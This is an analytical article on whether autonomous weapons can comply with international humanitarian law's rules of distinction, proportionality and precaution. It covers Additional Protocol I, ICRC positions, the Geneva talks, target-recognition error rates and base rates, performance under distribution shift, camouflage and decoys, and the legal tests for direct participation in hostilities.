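# Whether machine judgement can meet the legal standards of distinction and proportionality

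## The rules on attack and how autonomous weapons choose targets

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war, governs how all parties to an armed conflict may fight, whoever started it. Its rules on attack require a force to aim only at fighters and military objects, and to hold back when it expects civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain. With most weapons, the person who fires also picks the target. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Governments, scholars and campaigners have argued since 2013 about whether anyone can use such a weapon within the rules.

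The competing views on machine judgement all accept that international humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons. The states that discuss these weapons in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), agreed on this in 2019. The United Nations General Assembly has since reaffirmed, in resolution 80/57, that nobody may use an autonomous weapon that cannot operate within that law. The views differ on whether machines can, or need to, make the judgements that the rules on attack require. The first is that machines cannot make them, because they depend on context and values. The second is that machines may make them if they perform well enough. The third is that machines need not make them, because the person who uses the weapon judges the attack before it starts.

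*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, traced much of the dispute to two readings of the law. If the law regulates only effects, a force may combine people and machines in any way that produces lawful effects. If it also requires people to evaluate and judge, good results from a machine are not enough. The study found no general answer in international humanitarian law to how much human involvement is required.

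### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main written source for the rules on attack is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 49 defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, whether offensive or defensive. A gun that only shoots down incoming missiles therefore carries out attacks in the legal sense, and the rules below apply to it.

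The rule of distinction in Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, and Article 52 forbids attacks on civilian objects. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters gain protection by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to keep fighting.

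Article 51 also forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever the attacker's intentions. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, or if it uses a weapon whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Few armies would build an autonomous weapon to hunt civilians, but one might well launch such a weapon into a district without knowing what besides enemy vehicles could trigger it. That would break the rule even if the army meant to hit only tanks.

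The proportionality rule applies once the target itself is lawful. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits an attack if the deaths, injuries and damage that civilians may be expected to suffer from it would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Two features of this wording matter for machines. First, an attack that kills civilians can still be lawful, depending on how the harm compares with the military advantage, and the treaty gives no formula for that comparison. Second, both sides of the comparison are forecasts, so an attack may have been lawful even if it killed far more civilians than anyone could have foreseen, or unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody.

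Article 57 puts these prohibitions into practice by setting out the precautions that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must take. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack that they expect to be disproportionate. Where several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. They should give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances rule it out. Even after launch, the attacker must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military, so what these duties require depends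 on what the attacker can actually do.

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States, Israel, India and Türkiye have not joined Additional Protocol I. Customary law still binds them. It consists of rules that arise from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, has published a study that lists such rules by number. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* pairs the Protocol's articles with these numbered rules.

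| Rule | Additional Protocol I | ICRC study of customary law |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives | Articles 48, 51(2), 52(1) | Rules 1 and 7 |
| Definition of a military objective | Article 52(2) | Rule 8 |
| No indiscriminate attacks | Article 51(4) | Rules 11 to 13 |
| No disproportionate attacks | Articles 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Rule 14 |
| Precautions in attack | Article 57 | Rules 15 to 21 |

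On this account, the three rules bind every state. A state outside the Protocol can accept that and still dispute how closely customary law follows a particular text. Türkiye did so in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript of the Geneva talks. Its delegate said that it was ready to join a consensus on the group's report, but that this did not mean it acknowledged the report's formulations as settled custom.

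### When an object counts as a military objective

Article 52(2) sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its "nature, location, purpose or use", and its total or partial destruction, capture or neutralisation must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An object that fails either condition is a civilian object, and an attack on it is unlawful.

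Tanks, armoured personnel carriers, fighter jets, warships, military radars and weapons contribute to military action by their nature. They were made for war, and their contribution changes little from hour to hour. All other objects start out as civilian and become military objectives only through circumstances. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a hotel that temporarily houses troops, and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. "Use" refers to what an object is doing now, and "purpose" to what the enemy intends to do with it, so an attacker who relies on purpose has to work out the enemy's intentions.

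Whether an object is a lawful target can change over time. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers. The bus may be a lawful target only while the soldiers use it, yet its shape, heat and speed may stay the same throughout. The position paper draws a similar contrast between two weapons. One is set to react to the signature of one type of military submarine, and a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger it. The other is set to react to the utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, and it may well strike civilians fleeing in trucks of the same shape.

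An object that is military "by nature" must still meet the second part of the test, and a tank in a museum fails it because it offers no military advantage. The category is useful to an attacker because judgements about objects in it tend to stay valid. If a commander judges on Monday that enemy tanks of a certain type are military objectives, the judgement will probably still hold on Tuesday, which is much less safe to assume of a hotel.

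### What counts as an autonomous weapon

No treaty defines autonomous weapons. The ICRC defines them as weapon systems that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after activation, a definition Boulanin and colleagues largely share. The definition does not require a weapon to use artificial intelligence or to be lethal. A landmine that explodes under a certain weight meets it, and the ICRC considers such mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. The Geneva talks use the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but Boulanin and colleagues omit "lethal" because they argue that lethality depends more on how people use a weapon than on how they design it.

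The wording has been contentious because it determines which weapons any new rules would cover. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft under discussion at the end of 2025, referred to systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. An earlier version had only "select and engage". The *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, from Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks, described "identify" as one of the most debated issues of the week. Some feared that adding it would exclude many systems from the rules. A mine, for example, reacts to pressure and arguably identifies nothing.

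In September 2026 the chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record the group's understanding that the characterisation in the text it was about to adopt depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose or primary function. The group had considered contrary proposals but not adopted them. Under that reading, a naval gun with a fully automatic mode would fall within the characterisation even if its crew usually aimed it themselves.

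The chair also distinguished two ways of assigning targets. In the first, a commander finds a particular enemy formation and sends a weapon against it, so people have determined the group of targets. In the second, a commander gives the weapon a category, such as any tank of a certain type, and the weapon selects which objects in that category to strike. A system that can work from a category falls within the characterisation.

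The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to the chair's remarks to a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The characterisation is still a working one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the November review conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because of opposition from the United States and Russia.

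Two related technologies fall outside the ICRC's definition. The first is autonomy in navigation alone, as in a drone that flies itself to a point on the map or a missile that locks on to a target a person has already chosen. In both cases, a person still chooses the target. The second is decision-support systems, which help people decide, for instance by recommending targets or estimating harm, but leave the decision to strike to a person. The same recognition software could be used in a decision-support system or an autonomous weapon, but a decision-support system requires a person to act between the recommendation and the shot. A person who approves every recommendation unread would keep the system outside the definition while adding little judgement to the attack.

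### From activation to strike

An army might use loitering munitions, which are flying bombs that circle an area until they detect a target, to destroy an enemy's air-defence radars. Well before launch, engineers build a target profile, a generalised set of sensor features that represents a type of target. A radar's profile might be a pattern of radio emissions, while a vehicle's might combine its shape, infrared or radar signature, speed and direction of travel. The commander then decides where and for how long the munitions will search, and activates them. After that, they can strike without further human input.

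Once a munition is in the air, its sensors may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals, depending on its design. Software compares the measurements with the target profile and triggers a strike if the match is close enough. The commander chooses a type of object, such as a radar, along with an area and a period, but will probably not know beforehand which radar will trigger the strike, or exactly when or where.

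Boulanin and colleagues describe the result as a decision made further in advance than with other weapons, based on assumptions about the circumstances at the time of the strike. This is useful to armies because the weapon can work where the enemy has jammed communications and can react faster than a person. But the assumptions may no longer hold when the weapon strikes, for example if the radar crew has parked next to a clinic since it was activated.

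According to the ICRC, the performance of a weapon that selects targets by profile depends on whether everything that fits the profile is in fact a military objective, how accurately the sensors measure, how reliably the software triggers the strike, and how accurately the munition hits. Engineers can work on the last three as they would on any machine. But if the profile is flawed, the weapon can function perfectly and still strike something that is not a military objective.

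A match shows that an object resembles a type of target. It does not show that destroying this particular object now would offer the definite military advantage that Article 52 requires, or who is standing nearby, unless the designers have added a further check. In the basic sequence, the weapon applies criteria that people wrote earlier instead of the legal test itself. Those criteria are only as reliable as the link between resembling the type and being a lawful target at that moment. The link is strong for a warship on the open sea but weak for a truck in a town, and the enemy has every incentive to weaken it further through decoys, false signals or hacking.

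### Systems in use and the limits on them

Countries are already developing and using weapons that can select targets and apply force without human intervention, according to AFP's (2026) report on the September agreement in Geneva. Most of the established types are defensive. Close-in weapon systems are rapid-firing guns, typically on warships, that shoot down missiles in the last seconds of their approach. Active protection systems defend armoured vehicles against incoming rockets and missiles. In both cases, there is often too little time for a person to aim. The ICRC also counts sensor-fused munitions and certain loitering munitions as autonomous weapons. Sensor-fused munitions scan for a vehicle beneath them as they fall and fire when they detect one.

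Militaries have mostly used these systems under tight limits. According to the ICRC, the typical targets are military objectives by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. Most of the systems operate only where there are no civilians, or where barriers keep civilians out. Many stay fixed in one place, and almost all have a human operator who supervises in real time and can intervene. The ICRC gives no counts to support "most" and "almost all", but the pattern is plausible, and it limits what can be inferred from past use. For example, ship-defence guns engage fast, distinctive objects in nearly empty surroundings, so a good record there is weak evidence about what a similar machine would do in a city.

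Mines are the exception, as armies have laid them with far less restraint. The harm to civilians led states first to restrict mines and then to ban anti-personnel mines in a 1997 treaty that most states have joined.

The constraints on other systems are now loosening. The ICRC points to offensive loitering munitions, swarms, artificial intelligence in targeting, and a widening range of targets and situations. It wants states to write present practice into law by limiting autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature and prohibiting their use against people. Earlier versions of the Geneva text included the first limit, but the draft that states took up in August 2026 did not, and the ICRC asked them to restore it.

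## Recognising military objects from sensor data

A rule that confines autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature protects civilians only if the weapons can tell those objects from everything else. Engineers call this task automatic target recognition, and armed forces already have software for it. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) lists several examples, including Project Maven, an American programme that detects, classifies and tracks objects in video, and TALIOS, a pod on the French Rafale fighter that does similar work on data from its sensors. In an autonomous weapon, nobody checks the software's findings before the strike, so a recognition error can lead to an attack on the wrong object.

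### From sensor reading to strike

Suppose a drone uses a camera to search a road for tanks. The camera's sensor turns light into a grid of numbers. A detector, usually a neural network, picks out regions of the grid that resemble an object and draws a box around each. A classifier assigns each box a class, such as "tank" or "truck". Many current networks do both jobs in one pass. The network is trained on pictures that people have labelled, and the labels determine which distinctions it can learn.

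Each box has a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. The designers or users set a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it. A tracker then links the remaining boxes from one frame to the next, so a tank that passes behind a tree still counts as one tank. In an autonomous weapon, an object that fits the target profile for long enough triggers the strike.

Lowering the threshold detects more tanks but also mistakes more other objects for tanks. No threshold avoids both missed tanks and false alarms unless every tank scores higher than everything else on the road. Choosing a threshold is partly a legal decision because the law has rules for cases of doubt.

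### Error rates and base rates

Sensitivity is the share of targets that a system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-targets that it flags. A manufacturer can measure both on a test range, but a commander needs to know the system's precision, which is the share of flagged objects that are targets. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of targets among all the objects the system examines.

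In an area with 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military, a weapon with a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 19 of the military vehicles and about 10 of the 980 civilian ones. If it struck everything it flagged, about a third of its targets would be civilian. If 200 of the 1,000 vehicles were military, the same weapon would flag 190 military vehicles and 8 civilian ones, and only about 4% of its targets would be civilian.

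If *p* is the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false positive rate, precision is *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). In the table, sensitivity stays at 95% while the base rate and false positive rate vary.

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | False positive rate | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Civilian share of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 190 | 8 | 4% |
| 20 | 1% | 19 | about 10 | 34% |
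| 2 | 1% | about 2 | about 10 | 84% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 19 | about 1 | 5% |
| 20 | 3% | 19 | about 29 | 61% |

A weapon that performs acceptably against an armoured column in open country can become unacceptable in a town, even if the weapon itself is unchanged. Where only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military, engineers would have to cut the false positive rate by a factor of about twelve to bring the civilian share of vehicles identified as military back to 4%.

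The share of wrong targets may not be the right legal measure. In the ICRC's view, activating a weapon against a type of military vehicle is an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. The area with 200 military vehicles also fails this test, because the user can expect eight civilian vehicles to trigger strikes. A state that tolerates some rate of honest error would judge the two areas differently.

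A false positive rate should also state whether it is measured per vehicle, per frame or by some other unit. The example assumes one classification per vehicle, but a drone's camera may record the same car in hundreds of frames. If the software had an independent 1% chance of error in each of 100 frames, it would have a 63% chance of flagging the car at least once. Designers can guard against this by requiring a match in several frames. This helps less than multiplying the probabilities suggests, because successive frames show the car from nearly the same angle and the software tends to repeat the same mistake.

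A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the objects it scores at 0.9, nine in ten are what it reports. A change in the base rate, here the share of vehicles that are military, is enough to upset calibration, even if every vehicle looks the same as before. Where a fifth of the vehicles are military, the example weapon is right about 96% of the time when it flags one. Where one in fifty is military, it is right about 66% of the time, so if the software still reports 96%, it is badly overconfident.

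### Performance in unfamiliar conditions

Distribution shift occurs when the conditions of use differ from the data on which engineers trained or tested a system. The base rate may change, as in the example, and the objects may look different, for instance because of a new camera angle, snow or nets.

An early public example is a US Air Force test of an experimental recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) summarised that December, reported Major General Daniel Simpson's description of the test. The program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view, then several missiles in data from a second sensor that looked down from almost directly above. Simpson said its accuracy in the new conditions was "maybe about 25 percent", while its stated confidence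 was 90%. He blamed the training data.

This evidence is thin: a general's spoken summary, without a sample size or a published method, of a program that is now at least five years old. But it illustrates a limit of confidence thresholds, which filter out errors only if the software's confidence falls when its accuracy does. In Simpson's account the confidence stayed high, so even a cautious threshold might have let most of the errors through.

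Recent experiments with published methods also show losses under distribution shift. Two are from the Dutch research organisation TNO. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on vehicles under foliage, nets and special coverings. Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026), in *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, trained a detector on three sets of infrared drone images and tested it on two others.

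Both teams scored their detectors by mean average precision. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects the detector finds, how many of its boxes are wrong and how closely the boxes fit, so a score of 57 does not mean the detector found 57% of the vehicles.

| Experiment | Familiar conditions | New conditions | New conditions, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues: camouflaged vehicles | 86.6 | 56.8 | 69.9 (artificial camouflage) |
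| Eker and colleagues: similar drone images | 63.3 | 50.8 | 67.5 (real images from the new set) |
| Eker and colleagues: images from much lower flights | 63.3 | 25.6 | 52.3 (real images from the new set) |

The detector's performance fell most on images from the low-flying drone. The drone flew at 5 to 20 metres, whereas most of the training images came from 80 metres or more, so the vehicles looked larger than those the detector had learned from. Training it on real infrared images from the new setting restored much of the lost performance. An army can collect such images in its own country, but it may have few from the place where it ends up fighting.

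The camouflage result, a fall of 30 points, is weak evidence of how often camouflage would lead a weapon to strike something civilian. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicles remained clearly visible, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart. A detector loses points for mistaking a self-propelled howitzer for a tank, even though both are military objects.

Weather can hinder recognition as much as camouflage. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) tested how well models that match pictures to written descriptions could identify 18 types of military vehicle. They covered growing parts of each picture with grey marks that imitated rain, snow or wide obstacles. Many small marks reduced accuracy more than a few large ones. With about 80% of the picture covered, one model lost 60 percentage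 points of accuracy in simulated rain, compared with 22 points behind broad bars.

The team also trained the final layer of another model on the vehicles, which raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. But in simulated snow, the trained version kept on average only 36% of its clear-weather accuracy, against 54% for the original. That works out to an average accuracy in snow of about 32% for the trained version and 30% for the original. A test on clear pictures alone would not have shown that the training brought almost no gain in snow. Larger models were more robust, so some of the weakness may shrink as models grow.

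Using civilian software does not solve the shortage of military images. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new military footage from France and Norway, with snow, rain and trees in the way. The best detector reached an average precision of about 29% under a lenient scoring rule. Under a stricter rule, none exceeded 10% on small objects seen from the air. Some of the low scores reflect a harmless error, in which the software drew a box around a tank but left out the gun barrel. A sensible army would train these detectors further before fielding them, so the scores do not estimate the error rate of a real weapon. They do support the team's conclusion that training on images from the intended setting is still crucial.

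Detection can become less reliable even at sea, where the link between a ship's appearance and its military character is strongest. *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) reports that one detector performed significantly worse on satellite images of tiny ships, which differ sharply from the usual test images. According to *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), most methods for finding small infrared targets assume that training and test images come from the same distribution.

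None of the vehicle experiments measured how often software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one, which is the false positive rate needed for the base-rate calculation. Stein's and van Woerden's teams used only military vehicles, and Eker's and Liezenga's teams put all vehicles into a single class. The experiments do show that recognition degrades under distribution shift.

Figures from military systems are scarce and rough. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then, and a single accuracy figure does not separate missed targets from false alarms. Still, the drop in bad conditions fits the pattern in the experiments.

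### Camouflage, patches and decoys

An enemy can deliberately alter the appearance of its vehicles, experimenting until it finds the change that most confuses a particular detector. One method is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that a computer has optimised to lower a detector's confidence. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes a test of such patches on three real cars, which the researchers filmed from the air in a car park and a side street. The patches cut the detector's confidence to between about 20% and 75% of its normal level. The design that worked best on the computer was not generally the one that worked best outdoors, so an attacker would also need physical trials. *VFACamou* (2026) reports that computer-generated camouflage for soldiers significantly reduced detection rates in tests on eight detectors, but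 that changing light and viewpoints make such patterns hard to keep effective.

All of these methods hide military objects. Missing a camouflaged tank is a military failure, but it does not violate the rule of distinction. The danger to civilians is indirect, because an army whose weapons keep missing camouflaged tanks has a reason to lower the detection threshold, which causes more civilian vehicles to be flagged as military. In the example with 20 military vehicles, if lowering the threshold restored the sensitivity to 95% but raised the false positive rate to 3%, the system would flag about 29 civilian vehicles alongside 19 military ones.

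Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. As a manufacturer, he has little reason to understate what the technology can do. He thought that automatic targeting suited large offensives against uncamouflaged targets, and said that at Aero Center an operator always commands the final strike.

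A decoy, such as a mock tank with the right outline and a heater inside, is built to fit the target profile. A strike on it wastes a munition and may hurt nobody, but if the decoy stands beside an apartment block, the strike could kill or injure the people inside. Decoys also raise the number of false positives, which makes that number a poor measure of how often the weapon would strike a civilian car.

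Designers can train recognition systems on examples of deception, but they need to know what the enemy will use. Stein and colleagues used an image-editing model to add camouflage to their training photographs. Recognition improved greatly for foliage and nets, which probably appear in many of the ordinary pictures used to train such a model. The artificial images did not help with multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering, and the average score fell from 75.4 to 70.9. The score rose to 76.5 after the team adapted the editing model with 14 pairs of images based on real examples, and to 79.8 with a larger share of artificial images. An enemy with a covering that nobody has photographed would keep its advantage for a while.

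### General models and the consistency of vision

These detectors are all narrow tools, but general models that answer questions about images have improved quickly. The largest one that van Woerden and colleagues tested named the right vehicle type in 88.5% of clear pictures without training on their dataset. Much stronger models have appeared since, so it is reasonable to ask whether the remaining errors will soon disappear.

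*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how consistently such models handle tasks that people find easy. Its 544 questions include counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. The team ran 18 models on each question several times and grouped the questions into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When the team required correct answers across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to about 86%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can reliably answer, also found consistent weaknesses.

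The gap between 97% and 86% is the useful result for weapons. A system that recognises a vehicle in a demonstration may fail on the next frame, or on the same vehicle seen from a slightly different angle, and a single success rate does not show this. The results are also evidence against assuming that a model that can prove theorems can count mugs.

The numbers themselves do not apply to weapons. The exam consists of questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the failure rate is a poor guide to performance on ordinary scenes. The pictures did not come from military sensors, and the models had no special training for the task. A detector that engineers have trained for years to find one type of radar might be far more consistent, but only testing it in the conditions where it will operate can show whether it is.

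### Objects that are military by use

Even a system that identifies every type of object correctly can mistake civilian objects for military ones when an object is military only because of how the enemy uses it. Suppose a town has 50 utility trucks of one model, and enemy soldiers are using five of them. A weapon whose target profile is that model would flag all 50, including the 45 civilian trucks. It would score 100% on a test range, because the engineers label each truck by model and not by who is driving it. Better cameras and more training pictures would not remove any of the 45 errors.

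The designers could narrow the profile by adding the direction of travel, the speed or the presence of other trucks. These features may correlate with military use for a time, but they do not establish it. A column of trucks speeding away from the front might carry troops or families. The ICRC argues that the signs of an enemy's intentions are too varied and too dependent on context for a standard profile. It concludes that users may not classify whole groups of objects as targets in advance, except, to some extent, objects that are military by nature.

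Vestner expects some of this difficulty to ease as the law changes. Software needs definite parameters, so armies that use it must turn qualitative legal judgements into quantitative ones, which Vestner argues will make the law of targeting more objective. That seems plausible for some terms, but a more exact definition of "use" would not help a weapon whose sensors cannot detect how the enemy is using the truck.

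A model that reasons about a whole scene has a better chance than a fixed profile of recognising a military object, at least where the object's use is visible. It could take account of soldiers climbing into a truck, or children getting out, without anyone having listed these events in advance. But current models still misread scenes of this kind. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), which presents a test of visual reasoning, includes a picture of several people around an aircraft and asks whether they are visitors or crew preparing it. Open access panels show that they are crew. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered "visitors" on all three attempts. The company chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it can't be used to estimate an error rate, and later models may well get it right. But a weapon would have to make a similar distinction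 at an airfield, where the same aircraft might be an exhibit or might be about to take off on a mission.

Some relevant facts, such as an enemy's plan to cross a bridge tomorrow, are not visible in any picture. To judge an object's purpose, a system needs intelligence from other sources. Maven already combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. According to Air Force Times, it also uses Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets. The result then depends on whether the records are up to date.

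On 28 February 2026 an American missile struck a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guards naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the coordinates came from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. When Air Force Times reported on the strike, there was still no official answer on whether software had helped select the target, and former military officials blamed people, not AI. If the preliminary account is right, better image recognition would not have been enough, because the error was in the record of how the building was used. The school had its own website, so a system that checked public sources before the launch might have caught the mistake, but a munition with only its own sensors and a stored profile could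 not have.

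## Telling fighters from civilians, and acting in doubt

A tank is a military object no matter who drives it, but a person's shape, heat and movement rarely show whether attacking them would be lawful. That depends on which organisation they belong to and what they are doing, and the answer can change within seconds. Autonomous weapons that target people therefore have this problem almost everywhere, which is one reason the ICRC wants states to ban them.

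### Whom a force may attack

A force may attack members of the enemy's regular armed forces at any time, whatever their job, unless they are medical or religious personnel or hors de combat. In a war between uniformed armies, most of these people are easy to identify. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, an article that defends autonomous weapons against their critics, argues that a weapon in such a war would mainly need to recognise enemy uniforms about as well as a soldier could, and that machines can already do this. The article treats conflicts in which fighters blend into the population as a separate, harder case.

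Armed groups that fight against a state rarely issue uniforms or identity cards consistently, and many of their supporters never fight. The ICRC's *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) counts a person as a member of such a group only if they have a "continuous combat function", meaning a lasting role that involves taking a direct part in the fighting. An opposing force may attack these members even when they are asleep. Recruiters, financiers and propagandists who do not fight remain civilians, even if the group depends on them. The same is true of a civilian who only cooks for the group, although a soldier who cooks for a state's army is a lawful target.

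The function may be visible in a uniform, a distinctive sign or certain weapons. Otherwise an attacker has to infer it from behaviour, such as repeated participation in attacks in circumstances that suggest a permanent role. That requires a record of the person's behaviour over time, which a munition does not have if it has only just detected them.

Everyone else is a civilian. Under Article 51(3) of Additional Protocol I, a civilian loses protection only by participating directly in hostilities, and only "for such time as" the participation lasts.

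### Direct participation in hostilities

No treaty defines direct participation in hostilities. The ICRC proposed three criteria, all of which an act must meet for a civilian to lose protection.

| Criterion | An act that meets it | An act that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects | Clearing mines that the enemy has laid | Refusing to work as an informant |
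| Direct causation: the harm follows in one causal step, or the act is an integral part of an operation that causes it | Driving ammunition to an active firing position | Driving ammunition from a factory to a port |
| Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another | Blocking a road so that insurgents can withdraw | Blocking a road while fleeing the fighting |

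The harm can be small or nonviolent, and it need not have happened yet. The causal test does not depend on distance or time. A person who plants a mine causes its harm directly even if it explodes a month later. Someone who serves food to soldiers contributes only indirectly, even in the middle of a battle.

Several of these pairs would look much the same on camera. The two ammunition trucks may be the same model with the same load and differ only in their journey. The truck is a military objective on both journeys, but on the way to the port its driver is a civilian, and the attacker must count the driver's probable death as civilian harm. A weapon with a profile that recognised ammunition trucks perfectly still could not determine from that profile whether to count the driver as a civilian.

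The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief makes the same movements climbing the fence whatever the motive, and even the journey might not reveal it. If the thief wants to sell the weapons for personal gain, the theft is not direct participation in hostilities and the thief remains protected. If the thief is taking them to aid the enemy, the theft is direct participation, and soldiers may attack the thief while it lasts.

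In the ICRC's account, belligerent nexus depends on the objective purpose of an act and not the private motives of the person committing it, so the weapon would not need to know the thief's motives. Almost all the experts the ICRC consulted agreed that nobody can reliably establish such motives during military operations. The test is whether an observer could reasonably perceive the act, in its circumstances, as designed to help one side by harming the other. Relevant evidence might include an intercepted call to an enemy commander, or a van full of fighters waiting outside the base. A machine could in principle use such evidence if it had access to it and could tell that it was relevant.

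Civilians lose protection from attack only while they participate directly in hostilities, which includes preparing for a specific attack, travelling to it and returning. Participation ends when the person has physically separated from the operation, for example by hiding the rifle and going back to other work. The person then regains protection, even if they have fought before and may fight again. Lawyers call this the "revolving door". The ICRC defends it by arguing that past participation does not reliably predict what a civilian will do next. If a commander activates a weapon at noon against people seen firing mortars at eleven, those people may have regained full civilian protection by the time the weapon finds them.

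### Disputes over the criteria

The guidance does not bind states, and lawyers dispute much of it. Schmitt (2010), in *Deconstructing Direct Participation in Hostilities*, objects that the threshold of harm counts damage to the enemy but not help to one's own side. For example, a civilian who repairs a bombed runway at a forward airfield does more to strengthen one army than to weaken the other. Schmitt would count acts likely to enhance a party's military operations or capacity. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, also finds the criteria too narrow and argues that they give humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity.

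Schmitt was one of about forty experts who worked on the guidance. A significant number, including Schmitt, asked the ICRC to remove their names after seeing the draft, and it published the text without a list of participants. One disagreement was over when members of an armed group lose civilian status. The guidance requires the group to belong to a party to the conflict, whereas Schmitt thinks that for targeting purposes it should matter whom the group is fighting against.

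Some disagreements concern conduct that a weapon might well encounter. According to the ICRC, the experts were divided over whether a person who builds improvised bombs merely adds to a group's capacity, like a worker in a munitions factory, or may in some circumstances already be preparing a particular attack. They also disagreed about when civilians who voluntarily shield a military target are participating directly. The ICRC's own answer depends on whether the shields physically obstruct the attacker, as they might in street fighting, or only make an air strike harder to justify legally. Just Security points readers to a published exchange on the issue between Schmitt and Nils Melzer, who defended the guidance.

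For an engineer, these are disagreements about how to label training data. Two armies that both take the law seriously could label the same bomb-maker differently. A low error rate would then show only that the software's classifications match the legal advice used to label its training data.

### The presumption of civilian status

Soldiers often cannot tell who is a fighter, so under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". The ICRC applies the same approach when it is unclear whether a civilian is participating directly in hostilities or whether someone has joined an armed group.

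The rule for objects, in Article 52(3), is narrower. It covers objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using one to contribute to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. In Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, two law professors at the US Military Academy, point out that this presumption concerns only an object's use, not its location or purpose. They also argue that the drafters chose "considered" instead of "presumed" in the rule for people because they wanted a rule that soldiers could follow, without courtroom burdens of proof.

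States differ on how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. The United Kingdom applies it only in cases of "substantial doubt". Norway's military manual calls for weighing the degree of doubt against the consequences of not attacking.

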